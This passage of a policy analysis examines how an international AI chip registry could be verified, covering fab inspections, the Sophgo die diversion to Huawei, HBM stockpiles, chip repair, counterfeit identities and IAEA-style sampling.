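The most direct remedy is to put foreign inspectors in the plants. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin inspections with inventory audits in less than a year. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspectors could examine chips partway through production and monitor some plants continuously. With a sample of wafers and their test results, inspectors could estimate yield instead of accepting the company's figure, but they would have to choose the wafers, since a company could otherwise offer its worst ones.

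This would matter most in China, where inspectors could not rely on foreign records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* summarises a proposal from the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would jointly audit chip companies and factories, with each government's own people checking the other's production. The summary understates the difficulty by describing all the relevant companies as being in the United States, China or states firmly under their control. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each have a say over part of the supply chain, and inspectors would need their consent too.

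Chipmakers would object mainly on grounds of secrecy, since a plant's yields and process settings are among its most valuable secrets. SMIC would have good reason to fear that American inspectors were also collecting information for export controls. Inspectors could reduce this risk by sealing their instruments and reporting only totals. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct cost of inspecting AI hardware would be at most about what states already accept for nuclear inspections.

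Governments could also track chipmaking machines. The hypothetical treaty that Baker analyses would require states to report these machines as well as chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose a presumption against transferring such equipment to states outside the agreement. A register of EUV machines would be short and fairly easy to check, but given SMIC's methods, states would also have to include DUV machines, which are much more common. The Chinese prototype suggests that they would have to include used machines and spare parts as well. Equipment makers would face paperwork, delayed repairs and lost sales. China's own equipment makers would also have to report, or the register would gradually become less useful as their machines improved.

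The last resort is to stop production, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do at any plant whose output inspectors could not track. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a plant has shut. Inspectors would need to interpret electricity data with some care, because an owner who hoped to reopen would keep the clean-room air systems running, and these draw power.

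Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Nvidia's sales of AI computing products came to $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025, or about $12 billion a month, so even a short worldwide halt would be very expensive. Halting wafer plants would also stop production of their many other products. Closing only the advanced packaging lines, which work mostly on AI chips, would cost less because the wafer plants could keep making phone and computer processors. That would work less well in China if the slower memory in Huawei's 950PR lets the company use less advanced packaging.

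A halt at SMIC would quickly affect China, since Huawei admitted in September that it could not make enough Ascend chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). No foreign government can shut down a Chinese plant, but other states could refuse to supply materials, spare parts and repairs. That would reduce output over months rather than days, and the threat will weaken as Chinese companies learn to provide these themselves.

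## Chip parts that a registry of finished units misses

Under most of the proposals, a chip gets its own record when it leaves the packaging line as a working accelerator. By then its dies and memory have passed through several companies. Some of those parts may still work after an owner writes the chip off. A state that collected enough parts could build or rebuild accelerators that no registry had listed.

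### The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo

American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but TSMC still made dies for Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023 and 2024, on orders from the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to BIS in August that Sophgo had ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denies doing any business with Huawei.

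The orders came to light when TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B in October 2024 and found a die that TSMC had made. The die reportedly matched one that Sophgo had ordered, and TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, according to Clarke in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. A laboratory could get a 910B because Huawei was selling them. If a state put such dies only in its own hidden data center, no one would have that chance to examine them.

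CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites government officials who put the number of dies at more than 2 million, while SemiAnalysis estimates more than 2.9 million. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, and CSIS's industry sources said that about 75 percent of these chips survived packaging, so the dies would be enough for roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million working 910Cs. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C runs trained models at about 60 percent of an H100's speed, so for that purpose they would match 450,000 to 650,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the finished chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e. That estimate is based on peak speed, so the comparison is loose, but one customer's orders may have given China about as much computing power as the whole black market in finished chips.

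A registry of finished accelerators would have had no entry for these dies when they left Taiwan. Huawei would have been the first company required to register anything, once the dies were packaged, and inspectors would have had no independent figure to check its declaration against.

### The American rules on bare dies

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The rule explains how a foundry, a plant that makes chips to other companies' designs, could make parts for a controlled chip without knowing it. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A customer could order a die just below that number and pay another company to package it into a chip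 that exceeded the American limits. Contracts might also forbid the foundry to study the design.

BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that manufacturers can check themselves. It presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- BIS has already vetted and approved the designer. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple.
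- An approved packaging company attests that the finished package has too few transistors. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts the limit at around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the year and on whether the chip has HBM.
- The designer is based in Taiwan or another trusted country, has no Chinese parent, and lets the foundry report its orders to BIS every quarter.

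The packager counts the transistors in the whole package, so a customer gains nothing by splitting a large chip into several small dies.

The rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS soon stopped enforcing. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS in July that this had reopened the route Huawei used. Moolenaar, a Republican, called the position ambiguous, though he believed TSMC and other foundries were still following the rule. Neither letter identified a new diversion.

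In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for unapproved designers in places where accelerators need a licence. Much of the change affected the packagers' route, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a Korean report on fears that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging firms would lose business. The change was meant to stop Chinese firms from ordering through paper companies in third countries. But BIS also formally ended the worldwide licence requirement. A front company with well-hidden Chinese owners in a country where no licence is needed may therefore still be able to get dies without BIS reviewing the order.

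A registry of accelerators would not record the data-center processors and networking chips that a large AI system also needs. SemiAnalysis believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting both from TSMC, the networking chips through shell companies. Getting them from TSMC leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies.

### Rejected and downgraded dies

After a foundry tests a wafer, it discards the dies that fail, and these never become registered chips. Other dies with faulty parts are sold as cheaper models with those parts switched off. Nvidia switches them off by blowing tiny electrical fuses on the die, according to CSIS.

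Nvidia also blew fuses on dies without defects. It made the A800 by slowing the links on A100s this way, leaving their processing power unchanged. The A800 fell outside the first American limits because they applied only to chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing and link speed. If a registry used a similar pair of thresholds, a company could remove thousands of powerful chips from it just by slowing their links. States could prevent this by basing registration on the die's design, regardless of what the maker later disables.

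Rejected dies need supervision too. The small hypothetical plant in the discussion of yield discards 216,000 dies a year. If 5 percent of those could still run at reduced speed, someone with access to the waste could collect 10,800 usable dies. Inspectors would have to watch the rejects being counted and crushed, as they would with finished chips.

### Memory stockpiles

HBM accounts for about half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, a Reuters story published by Dawn in August 2024, reported that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year because they expected American controls on it.

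BIS announced the controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks in all, 7 million of them in that last month. AI Frontiers values those 7 million at more than $1 billion. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. The dies from TSMC would have been enough for about 1.45 million before packaging losses, so Huawei had secured roughly matching quantities of both main parts.

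Much of this buying was legal, and a registry treaty would encourage more of it. Governments would probably negotiate in public for years, and a state that expected to join could stockpile dies and HBM in the meantime. If its first declaration covered only finished accelerators, it could omit these stocks without lying. States would therefore have to declare their dies and HBM on the same day as their finished chips.

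Some memory also reached China after the controls began. SemiAnalysis reported that two firms, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached, presumably to buyers who wanted only the memory. SemiAnalysis believes its reporting ended this trade. A registry of working accelerators would have missed the shipments because the chips did not work.

### Repair, spare boards and scrap

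Around a dozen firms in China legally repair advanced Nvidia chips, mainly H100s, that the United States bars Nvidia from selling there, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). One firm in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 chips a month and has a test room with space for 256 servers. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip, or roughly 6 to 11 percent of the price of a $25,000 H100. Another firm repairs up to 200 chips a month. They diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory and replace broken parts.

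The low price of repairs matters to a registry because it makes many "broken" accelerators worth fixing. Suppose a cloud company with 50,000 chips writes off 2,000 a year and sells them to a recycler. If a repair shop could restore 60 percent of them, 1,200 working accelerators would drop out of the registry every year, possibly without the cloud company's knowledge. In less than five years there would be enough for a training run of GPT-4's size. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prevent this by counting a broken chip as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The Shenzhen shops are a good reason to keep that rule, even if owners find it a nuisance.

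Repair would also help a covert program that already had its chips. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, and some of the H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years. A program with access to a repair shop would lose chips more slowly than their failure rate suggests. But repairers need spare memory and other parts, so controls on those would make a hidden stock harder to maintain.

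Spare boards can create a similar gap in countries where Nvidia does provide service. Nvidia usually replaces defective chips under warranty, which normally lasts three years, so service centers need a steady supply of replacements. If a registry counted servers, a replacement board carrying a working accelerator would not change the total, and the old one could disappear without the registry showing it. A bare board does no computing, but someone could use it to get a salvaged accelerator working again. A rule requiring service centers to take back one old accelerator for each new one, and to report any they did not receive, would be simpler than registering every board, which would be excessive.

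Destroying a chip has to include destroying its parts. If removing the serial plate were enough for a certificate of destruction, the die and memory would still be intact, and someone might put the serial number on another chip.

### Which unit to count

Each of these leaks is a reason to register smaller parts, but that requires many more records. The table shows how many records are needed for a server with eight accelerators, each built like the Ascend 910C with two dies and eight memory stacks.

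| Unit of account | Entries for one server | Entries for 1 million accelerators | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 125,000 | Accelerators removed from a server, and spares |
| Accelerator | 8 | 1 million | Parts before packaging or after a write-off |
| Die and memory stack | 80 | 10 million | Boards and parts that are not on the list |

Counting servers fails in the simplest case, when someone removes two accelerators from a machine and leaves the machine in place. Counting accelerators solves that problem but requires eight times as many entries.

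Registering every component in a world stock of 20 million accelerators of this design would take about 200 million entries. A database could hold them easily, but keeping them up to date would be harder. If the server changed hands four times, its owners would have to report 320 movements of parts. The registry could avoid this by linking each part to its accelerator at the packaging plant, so that only the accelerator's entry would need updating after a later sale.

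More seriously, inspectors cannot look at the parts inside a sealed package. They can read the accelerator's serial number and check that it runs, but they would have to trust the packager's record of which memory stacks it contains. Keeping separate entries for parts after packaging would therefore do little to help inspectors verify them, despite adding many records.

A mixed system seems best. Foundries would report dies by the wafer, and memory makers would report stacks by the shipment. The small hypothetical plant would then need 12,000 wafer records a year instead of 720,000 die records. Each accelerator would get its own entry when it was finished. After that, the registry would count parts again only if someone opened the accelerator for repair or scrapped it.

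### Matching parts to finished chips at the packaging plant

The mixed system depends on the packaging plant, which combines dies and memory into finished chips. Inspectors there would check that the number of dies foundries shipped equals the total in finished chips, rejects and stock. They would do the same for memory stacks, and would also check that the number of finished chips equals the number of new registry entries.

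This would probably have exposed the Sophgo scheme much sooner. TSMC would have reported shipping more than 2 million dies, and no declared packaging plant would have reported receiving them. With quarterly reports, the gap would have appeared within months. The check works only if the foundry also reports dies that the customer says are not for AI chips, so the registry would need a presumption like the one BIS uses. A minimum transistor count should keep most phone chips out of the registry.

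Reconciliation is weaker against a packaging company that exaggerates its losses. Suppose a plant packages a million chips of the 910C's design and ruins a quarter of them, the same share that Huawei's packagers reportedly ruined. If the company reports losing 27 percent, it can leave 20,000 working chips off the registry.

| One year at the plant | Packages | Dies | Memory stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
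| Assembled | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Registered as working | 730,000 | 1,460,000 | 5,840,000 |
| Reported as ruined | 270,000 | 540,000 | 2,160,000 |
| Actually ruined | 250,000 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Hidden | 20,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

The company's records would balance, because each hidden accelerator uses the right number of dies and memory stacks. Inspectors therefore couldn't use the memory records to expose the fraud, as they did with the false die yield in the earlier example. They would have to count the ruined packages and find 250,000 instead of the reported 270,000. They would also have to test a sample, in case the company had made up the difference with other items. Hiding 20,000 chips would be much easier to detect at a plant that ruined only 2 percent of its packages, because the company would have to report twice its actual loss.

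BIS already collects some of the necessary figures. For designers in the third category of its foundry rule, foundries report the products and quantities they sell each quarter. They do not have to report these figures for approved designers, so BIS gets no routine count of the dies that Nvidia or AMD orders. Packagers attest to transistor counts but do not have to report how many chips they finish. A registry would have to collect both numbers, along with the memory makers' deliveries.

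A count of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) deliveries would have to include sales to distributors. According to SemiAnalysis, Samsung sold much of its HBM to Chinese customers who passed it on to Huawei, so a count that began at the packaging plant would have missed those sales. Inspectors could instead start from Samsung's total and trace every stack. The Chinese government would have to account for the 13 million stacks already in China by showing inspectors finished chips, ruined packages or unopened boxes of HBM.

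## Copied, swapped and counterfeit chip identities

The registry's records depend on each number identifying one particular chip. If someone moves a number to another object, the records can look correct while the chip is elsewhere. Brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly relied on the same kind of mismatch when they put serial-number labels on dummy servers.

### Copying, swapping and inventing

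Copying puts one registered identity on two chips. A dealer with a smuggled H100 could give it the number of an H100 that a university lawfully owns. A buyer or customs officer who looked the number up would find a valid entry, and nothing would be missing from the university's account.

Swapping keeps a chip's registered identity at its declared site but attaches it to something worth less, such as an older accelerator, a broken one or an empty replica. The genuine chip can then go elsewhere without changing the count at the declared site.

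Inventing an identity means making up a number that belongs to no lawful chip. It could make a chip that a plant produced without recording it look registered, or fill an empty slot in an inventory.

Swapping would help a covert program most, because it removes chips from a monitored stock without leaving a shortfall. A program that already has undeclared chips in a hidden building doesn't need false identities for them, since nobody will check them there. Copied and invented numbers are more useful on the black market, where buyers, customs officers and repair shops handle the chips. They would also weaken the presumption against unregistered chips, because a smuggled chip with a plausible number would not look unregistered.

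### What each kind of identity proves

A printed serial number shows only that someone attached a label. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that labels on chips and racks may be forged and suggests using them as a first screen. Labels still help with honest record-keeping, and an inspector who has the maker's list of issued numbers can use it to spot invented ones. This check requires the maker to number each chip once and hand over a complete list.

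Makers can also write a number into the chip itself, in memory that accepts data only once. A new sticker doesn't change this number, so an inspector who reads it electronically would notice a simple swap. According to *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021), the extra memory is a heavy cost for a cheap memory chip. It would be a minor cost for a $25,000 accelerator. However, the number is not secret, so a counterfeit could report it too.

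Inspectors would also have to trust the chipmaker never to use a number twice. Every phone should have its own IMEI, a 15-digit number that identifies it to mobile networks, but the telecoms commentator Eric Priezkalns writes that several device-identification firms told him Chinese manufacturers were repeatedly using the same IMEIs.

A cryptographic key is much harder to copy, because the chip never reveals it. The maker fuses a secret key into each chip and publishes a matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public one. Replaying an old answer fails because the next random number will be different. Engineers call this process attestation, and Nvidia's H100 already has such a key. Researchers have published weaknesses in commercial attestation systems, and Ansari judges that these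 systems still fall well short of resisting a government that has the chips in its hands.

Scher and Thiergart note that someone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere it was not. But each chip has its own key, so hiding the removal of 5,300 chips this way would take 5,300 extractions. Ansari thinks physical attacks on thousands of chips are economically implausible even for a state, and worries more about a state tampering with the design, the foundry or the packaging plant, which could compromise a whole production run at once. Keys therefore require more trust in the manufacturer than serial numbers do. The manufacturer must not keep copies of the secret keys or certify chips that it has left out of the registry.

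An answer that arrives over a network shows only that the chip is reachable, not that it is in the rack the inspector is looking at. An inspector on site can disconnect the machine from outside networks before querying the chip. A remote verifier can time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometres of the server that sent the query. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version of this timing check for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. They add that someone who gained control of the servers could falsify the times.

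A chip's physical traits are the closest thing it has to a fingerprint. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing variations that the maker cannot deliberately reproduce and that differ even between chips cut from the same wafer. The registry would record each chip's responses when it is new, and inspectors would compare later readings with the record. The responses vary slightly between readings, so the system has to correct errors, and the work this takes grows with the square of the number of errors. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the security of PUFs and their effect on chip performance as open questions.

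A fingerprint proves only that a chip is the one someone enrolled. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) considers an attack in which a dishonest test facility observes a genuine chip's identity during registration and uses it to register a counterfeit. In its design, each chip sits inside a secure hardware module while it registers, and the ledger refuses any later registration under the same identity. For Huawei's chips, one government has power over the maker and its suppliers, so foreign inspectors would want to be on the packaging line when the first readings are taken.

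| Form of identity | One identity on two chips | Lesser chip in a registered chip's place | Invented identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped if inspectors have the maker's list |
| Number in the silicon | Harder, but possible | Stops a change of label | Stopped if inspectors have the maker's list |
| Secret key | Stopped while the key stays secret | Stopped if inspectors know which machine answered | Stopped unless the maker certifies a false chip |
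| Physical trait | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped unless someone enrols a false chip |

None of these identities proves that the whole chip works. A damaged accelerator might still sign a challenge correctly, so inspectors would also need to test speed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests setting a puzzle that only a large number of chips in one place could finish in time. Suppose 1,000 H100s need ten minutes. If 100 of them were replicas, the other 900 would need about 11 minutes 7 seconds, which inspectors would notice. Ten replicas would add only six seconds, which ordinary variation might hide. Timing each chip separately would be more sensitive but slower to arrange.

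### When two chips report one identity

A registry can catch some copies without any secure hardware, because each identity should have one holder and one location. If someone tries to register a number that another holder has already registered, officials know that something is wrong. Suppose a dealer sells 20 chips with numbers copied from lawful ones, each to a different buyer, and only one buyer in ten checks the registry. The chance that at least one buyer discovers the conflict is 88 percent.

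The identities have to be long enough that legitimate chips do not match by accident. If each of 20 million chips drew a random 32-bit number, about 47,000 pairs would share one, and officials would waste time investigating innocent owners. With 256 bits, an accidental match is practically impossible.

Officials cannot tell from a match which chip is genuine. India's Department of Telecommunications' *DoT issues directions for pre-installation of Sanchar Saathi App in mobile handsets* (2025) says that copied IMEIs cause the same number to work in different phones in different places at once, which makes it hard to act against the number. Blocking the number also cuts off the person whose number was copied. For chips, a secret key or a recorded fingerprint would identify the genuine one, as long as the registry had enrolled it.

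The telecoms company iconectiv (2017) recommends that a national phone register keep "triplets", which link a handset to its user's subscription, and look for one IMEI in several triplets at the same time. Timing matters for chips too, because a chip reported in Kuala Lumpur in January and in Jakarta in April may have been moved rather than copied. To tell the difference, a registry that owners update every 90 days would need to record transfers or require all owners to report as of the same day.

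Duplicate checks fail if the second chip with the same identity never reports. A phone has to give its identification number to a network before it can make a call, but an AI chip can train a model in a building with no outside connection. The checks can therefore find copies that circulate in the open market, but not copies that stay in a hidden data center.

Swapped chips are easier to expose because their identities are at declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. An owner who had replaced the genuine chip would have to get it back in time or send a replica. Staff receiving the chips would need training to recognise replicas and serial numbers moved from one chip to another. Switching each chip on and checking its key would be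 more reliable than reading the label.

### Phones, cars and medicines

Other registries have dealt with false identities for years, and the largest reported counts come from phone registers. Bangladesh began running its National Equipment Identity Register on January 1, 2026, and within days the government published figures on copied and fake IMEIs, the numbers that identify phones. *Millions of ‘cloned handsets’ to remain active in Bangladesh despite NEIR rollout* (2026) reports that a single IMEI, made up of fourteen nines, was linked to about 39.1 million phones over a decade. Another 586,331 devices had an IMEI of zero.

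TBS Graduates' *We assumed widespread use of cloned, fake phones* explains that officials reached this figure by counting combinations of identity document, phone number and IMEI, so one phone could appear several times. Some entries may also have been security cameras or other connected devices. The figure shows that operators accepted an obviously false number for years, but it does not measure the rate of counterfeiting.

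Blocking invented numbers is fairly simple. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, allocates ranges of numbers to phone models, and operators can download the list, according to its *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026). A zero would fail a check against that list. The check cannot catch a number copied from a genuine phone, because that number is in a valid range.

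By 2021 Pakistan's telecoms regulator had blocked about 26 million fake and replica devices, according to Daily Ausaf's *PTA blocks nearly 26.03 million fake & replica mobile devices*. It had also identified about 880,780 copied IMEIs connected with 5.28 million phone numbers, or about six numbers per IMEI. In April 2026 Pakistani phone makers were still complaining that counterfeiters copied IMEIs from legally imported phones, Dawn's *Mobile makers urge crackdown on smuggled, cloned phones* reports. Reuse was much heavier in Azerbaijan, where 12,589 copied codes were connected with more than 1.3 million phone numbers, an average of more than 100 each, according to AmCham Azerbaijan's *12.5 thousand IMEI codes connected to the network*.

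Azerbaijan restricted the copied codes but let existing phones keep working with the phone numbers they already used. Bangladesh tagged its suspect phones "grey" and promised not to disconnect any phone in use before the system launched. Phone traders had blocked roads in protest, and some vandalised the regulator's office on launch day. Disconnecting millions of people who had bought their phones in good faith would have been harsh, but the decision not to do so left the old copies in use. Governments considering an amnesty for smuggled AI chips would face a similar choice, with far fewer owners and much more at stake for each device.

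Car thieves give a stolen car the vehicle identification number (VIN), the 17-character code that identifies a car, of a lawfully registered car of the same model. They often choose one registered in another state or country, because a single register would show the duplicate. The United States runs a national title database partly so that state officials can check a VIN across state lines before they issue a new title. A universal chip registry would make duplicates easier to spot, because it would hold every member state's chips in one system. Reliable rates for cloned cars are hard to find, since the police can count only the clones they discover.

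Medicine packs come closest to what a chip registry would need, because each pack has its own number and a record of when it was dispensed. Since February 2019, prescription medicines in most of the EU have carried a barcode with a unique identifier and a device that shows whether anyone has opened the pack. The pharmacist scans the code when dispensing the pack, and the system marks the number as used. Anyone who later scans a copy of the code gets an alert.

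The system caught counterfeit Ozempic, a diabetes drug, in October 2023. Pens at wholesalers in the EU and the UK had serial numbers copied from genuine packs, but scanning showed that those numbers were inactive, according to the European Medicines Agency's *EMA alerts EU patients and healthcare professionals to reports of falsified Ozempic*. That month the Austrian medicines regulator, BASG, investigated suspected fakes that a patient had obtained from a physician. BASG's *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023) says that these pens probably did not come from a pharmacy. A physician who buys pens outside the legal supply chain has no reason to scan them.

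The measured weakness is in how people use the system. The European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) reports that in September 2023, 26 percent of medicines with safety features were not checked out when dispensed. By March 2024 only six of about 116,000 pharmacies were still unconnected, so access was no longer the main difficulty. Some pharmacists admitted skipping the scan because it set off too many potentially false alerts, which delayed them and annoyed patients.

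If nobody checks a number out, it stays active and a counterfeiter could still use it. The same would happen if a registry left a chip's entry open after the chip was destroyed, so the registry should use the destruction certificate to close the entry the same day. A chip registry would also need to keep false alarms rare. If one entry in a thousand triggered a false alert each quarter, 20 million chips would produce 20,000 false alerts a quarter, and inspectors would soon have the same reason to ignore alerts that pharmacists have.

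The Commission counts 11 confirmed cases of falsified medicines since 2019, compared with 30 potential cases between 2011 and 2016. It cautions that countries classify cases differently and that some may go undetected, so the fall does not prove that the barcodes worked. Most of the falsified medicines that authorities found were outside the legal supply chain, often on unauthorised websites. A working chip registry would probably have a similar effect on smugglers, pushing them out of ordinary sales channels without necessarily stopping them.

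### Older chips without secure identities

Some chips already in use may have only a serial number or a readable code. If such a chip has secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off, the maker could use a software update to generate a random identity and store it there, as *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes. Inspectors should be present to stop owners from enrolling weaker chips under the entries for better ones. Before a chip gets its new identity, they should check its old serial number against the maker's sales records, because otherwise a smuggled chip would end up looking as legitimate as any other.

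Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a secondary processor beside an existing chip to report its location. The key would be in the added device, so inspectors would have to attach it to the chip in a way that revealed any attempt to separate them. Scher and Thiergart think a more ambitious add-on, a secure processor that could also monitor what a chip is doing, could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips.

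Recording a chip's physical fingerprint is possible in principle but slow. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023) describes a method that catalogues a component's internal layout with an electron microscope. This can take several hours per component and often requires opening the package. At three hours each, 10,000 chips would keep one microscope running nonstop for more than three years, and few owners would let anyone open a working accelerator. The survey also describes an electrical test that works because probing or even scratching a chip changes its impedance. Inspectors could perhaps record a chip's impedance and measure it again later to check whether someone had opened the chip.

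Where none of this is practical, inspectors could use seals, cameras and repeated visits, which identify a chip by showing that it has not been moved. Doing this everywhere is expensive, so states might gather their older chips into fewer buildings or pay owners to scrap them early.

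## Checking declared chips by sampling

A secure identity is useful only if somebody checks it, and nobody could check every chip. Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, checking 20 million chips once a year would take 20,000 inspectors, and the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Inspectors would therefore have to check a random sample and work out how much they could infer from a clean result.

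### How many chips to check

Suppose a state declares N chips but D of them are missing. Inspectors choose n serial numbers at random from the registry and ask to see those chips. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, so its chance of escaping is 1 − n/N. The inspectors overlook the diversion only if all D chips escape, which has a probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. If they can accept a probability β of overlooking it, they set the two equal and solve for n:

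n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

The IAEA (2022) gives the same formula in its glossary of nuclear safeguards. The formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary, because it ignores that when one missing chip is left out of the sample, the others are slightly more likely to be in it. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact answer is at most three checks lower in the cases that matter to nuclear inspectors.

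The table shows the results for a million declared chips and β = 0.05, which means a detection probability of 95 percent.

| Chips missing | Share of the stock | Chips to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | About 2,990 |
| 100 | 0.01% | About 29,500 |

The number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the missing share, so detecting a loss of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks. Three hundred checks would reveal a loss of 1 percent of the world's 20 million chips, but that is 200,000 chips. Inspectors would have to check about 59,800 chips to notice a loss of 1,000.

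Nuclear inspectors sometimes aim for less than a 95 percent chance of detection. The IAEA accepts a higher chance of missing a diversion at less sensitive facilities and in states it has more reason to trust, according to Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*. A lower target can also make sense if inspectors come back often. For a 50 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing, they would need only about 690 checks per visit. Four such visits in a year, each with a fresh sample, would have a 94 percent chance of finding the loss. They would take slightly fewer checks in total than one large round aiming for 95 percent, with a good chance of finding it months earlier.

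### When the missing chips come from one site

The formula treats every chip as equally easy to reach, but inspectors have to travel to buildings. Suppose the million chips are at 1,000 sites with 1,000 chips each, and the state has emptied one site. If inspectors choose sites at random, N = 1,000 and D = 1, and the formula gives 950 visits. Choosing 2,990 individual chips instead would not reduce travel, because those chips would be at about 950 sites.

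If inspectors count every chip at each site they visit, the number of visits they need falls quickly as the state takes the same 1,000 chips from more sites.

| Where the 1,000 chips are missing | Random visits needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| All the chips at 1 site | 950 |
| 100 chips at each of 10 sites | About 260 |
| 10 chips at each of 100 sites | About 30 |
| 1 chip at each of 1,000 sites | 1 |

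A state that understood this would empty whole buildings, but a large diversion would still involve several of them. Taking 5,300 chips, the number in the GPT-4 example, would affect at least six of the 1,000 sites and reduce the visits needed to about 390.

Inspectors could also start with declared sites whose electricity use doesn't match their declared chips, since a data center draws little power once its chips are removed. They should still choose some sites at random, because a state could learn to fake whatever signs inspectors relied on.

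Travel could easily become the main limit on inspections. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. Visiting 95 percent of 10,000 data centers would take more than three times as many. Most data centers probably contain few or no AI chips, and Baker suggests that governments could keep the number of inspections manageable by authorising only a limited number of sites to hold the most advanced chips. With fewer, larger sites, each visit would cover more chips, but owners would have less freedom over where to build.

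### Quantity and timeliness goals in nuclear safeguards

Inspectors have to decide how large a loss matters before they can choose a sample size. For nuclear material, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for processing losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium.

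In 1977, an IAEA advisory group proposed numerical goals for detecting diversion. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Besides the significant quantity, the goals covered how soon inspectors should notice a diversion, how likely they should be to notice it, and how often they could raise a false alarm.

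Inspectors also have to return more often when a state could more quickly use the material it had taken. The IAEA estimates that a state with its equipment ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months.

The IAEA's inspection goal at each facility therefore has two components. The quantity component is the work needed to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period. The timeliness component is more frequent checks for abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity all at once. A state could also take small amounts over a long period. Similarly, a cloud company that lost 15 chips a day would be 5,300 short within a year, and a brief visit might not reveal the loss.

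To check the quantity, inspectors do the accounting calculation described earlier and call any gap "material unaccounted for". Some gap is normal at plants that process nuclear material in bulk. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel, so a plant that separated 8 tonnes a year would have an uncertainty of about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits the analyst Miller's argument that the failure to meet the detection goals at large plutonium plants is a serious weakness of the whole system.

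The IAEA expects no gap between recorded and physical inventory for sealed fuel assemblies, because inspectors can count them individually. Inspectors could count chips the same way, so a registry could set much stricter goals than a plutonium plant could meet.

### A significant quantity of chips

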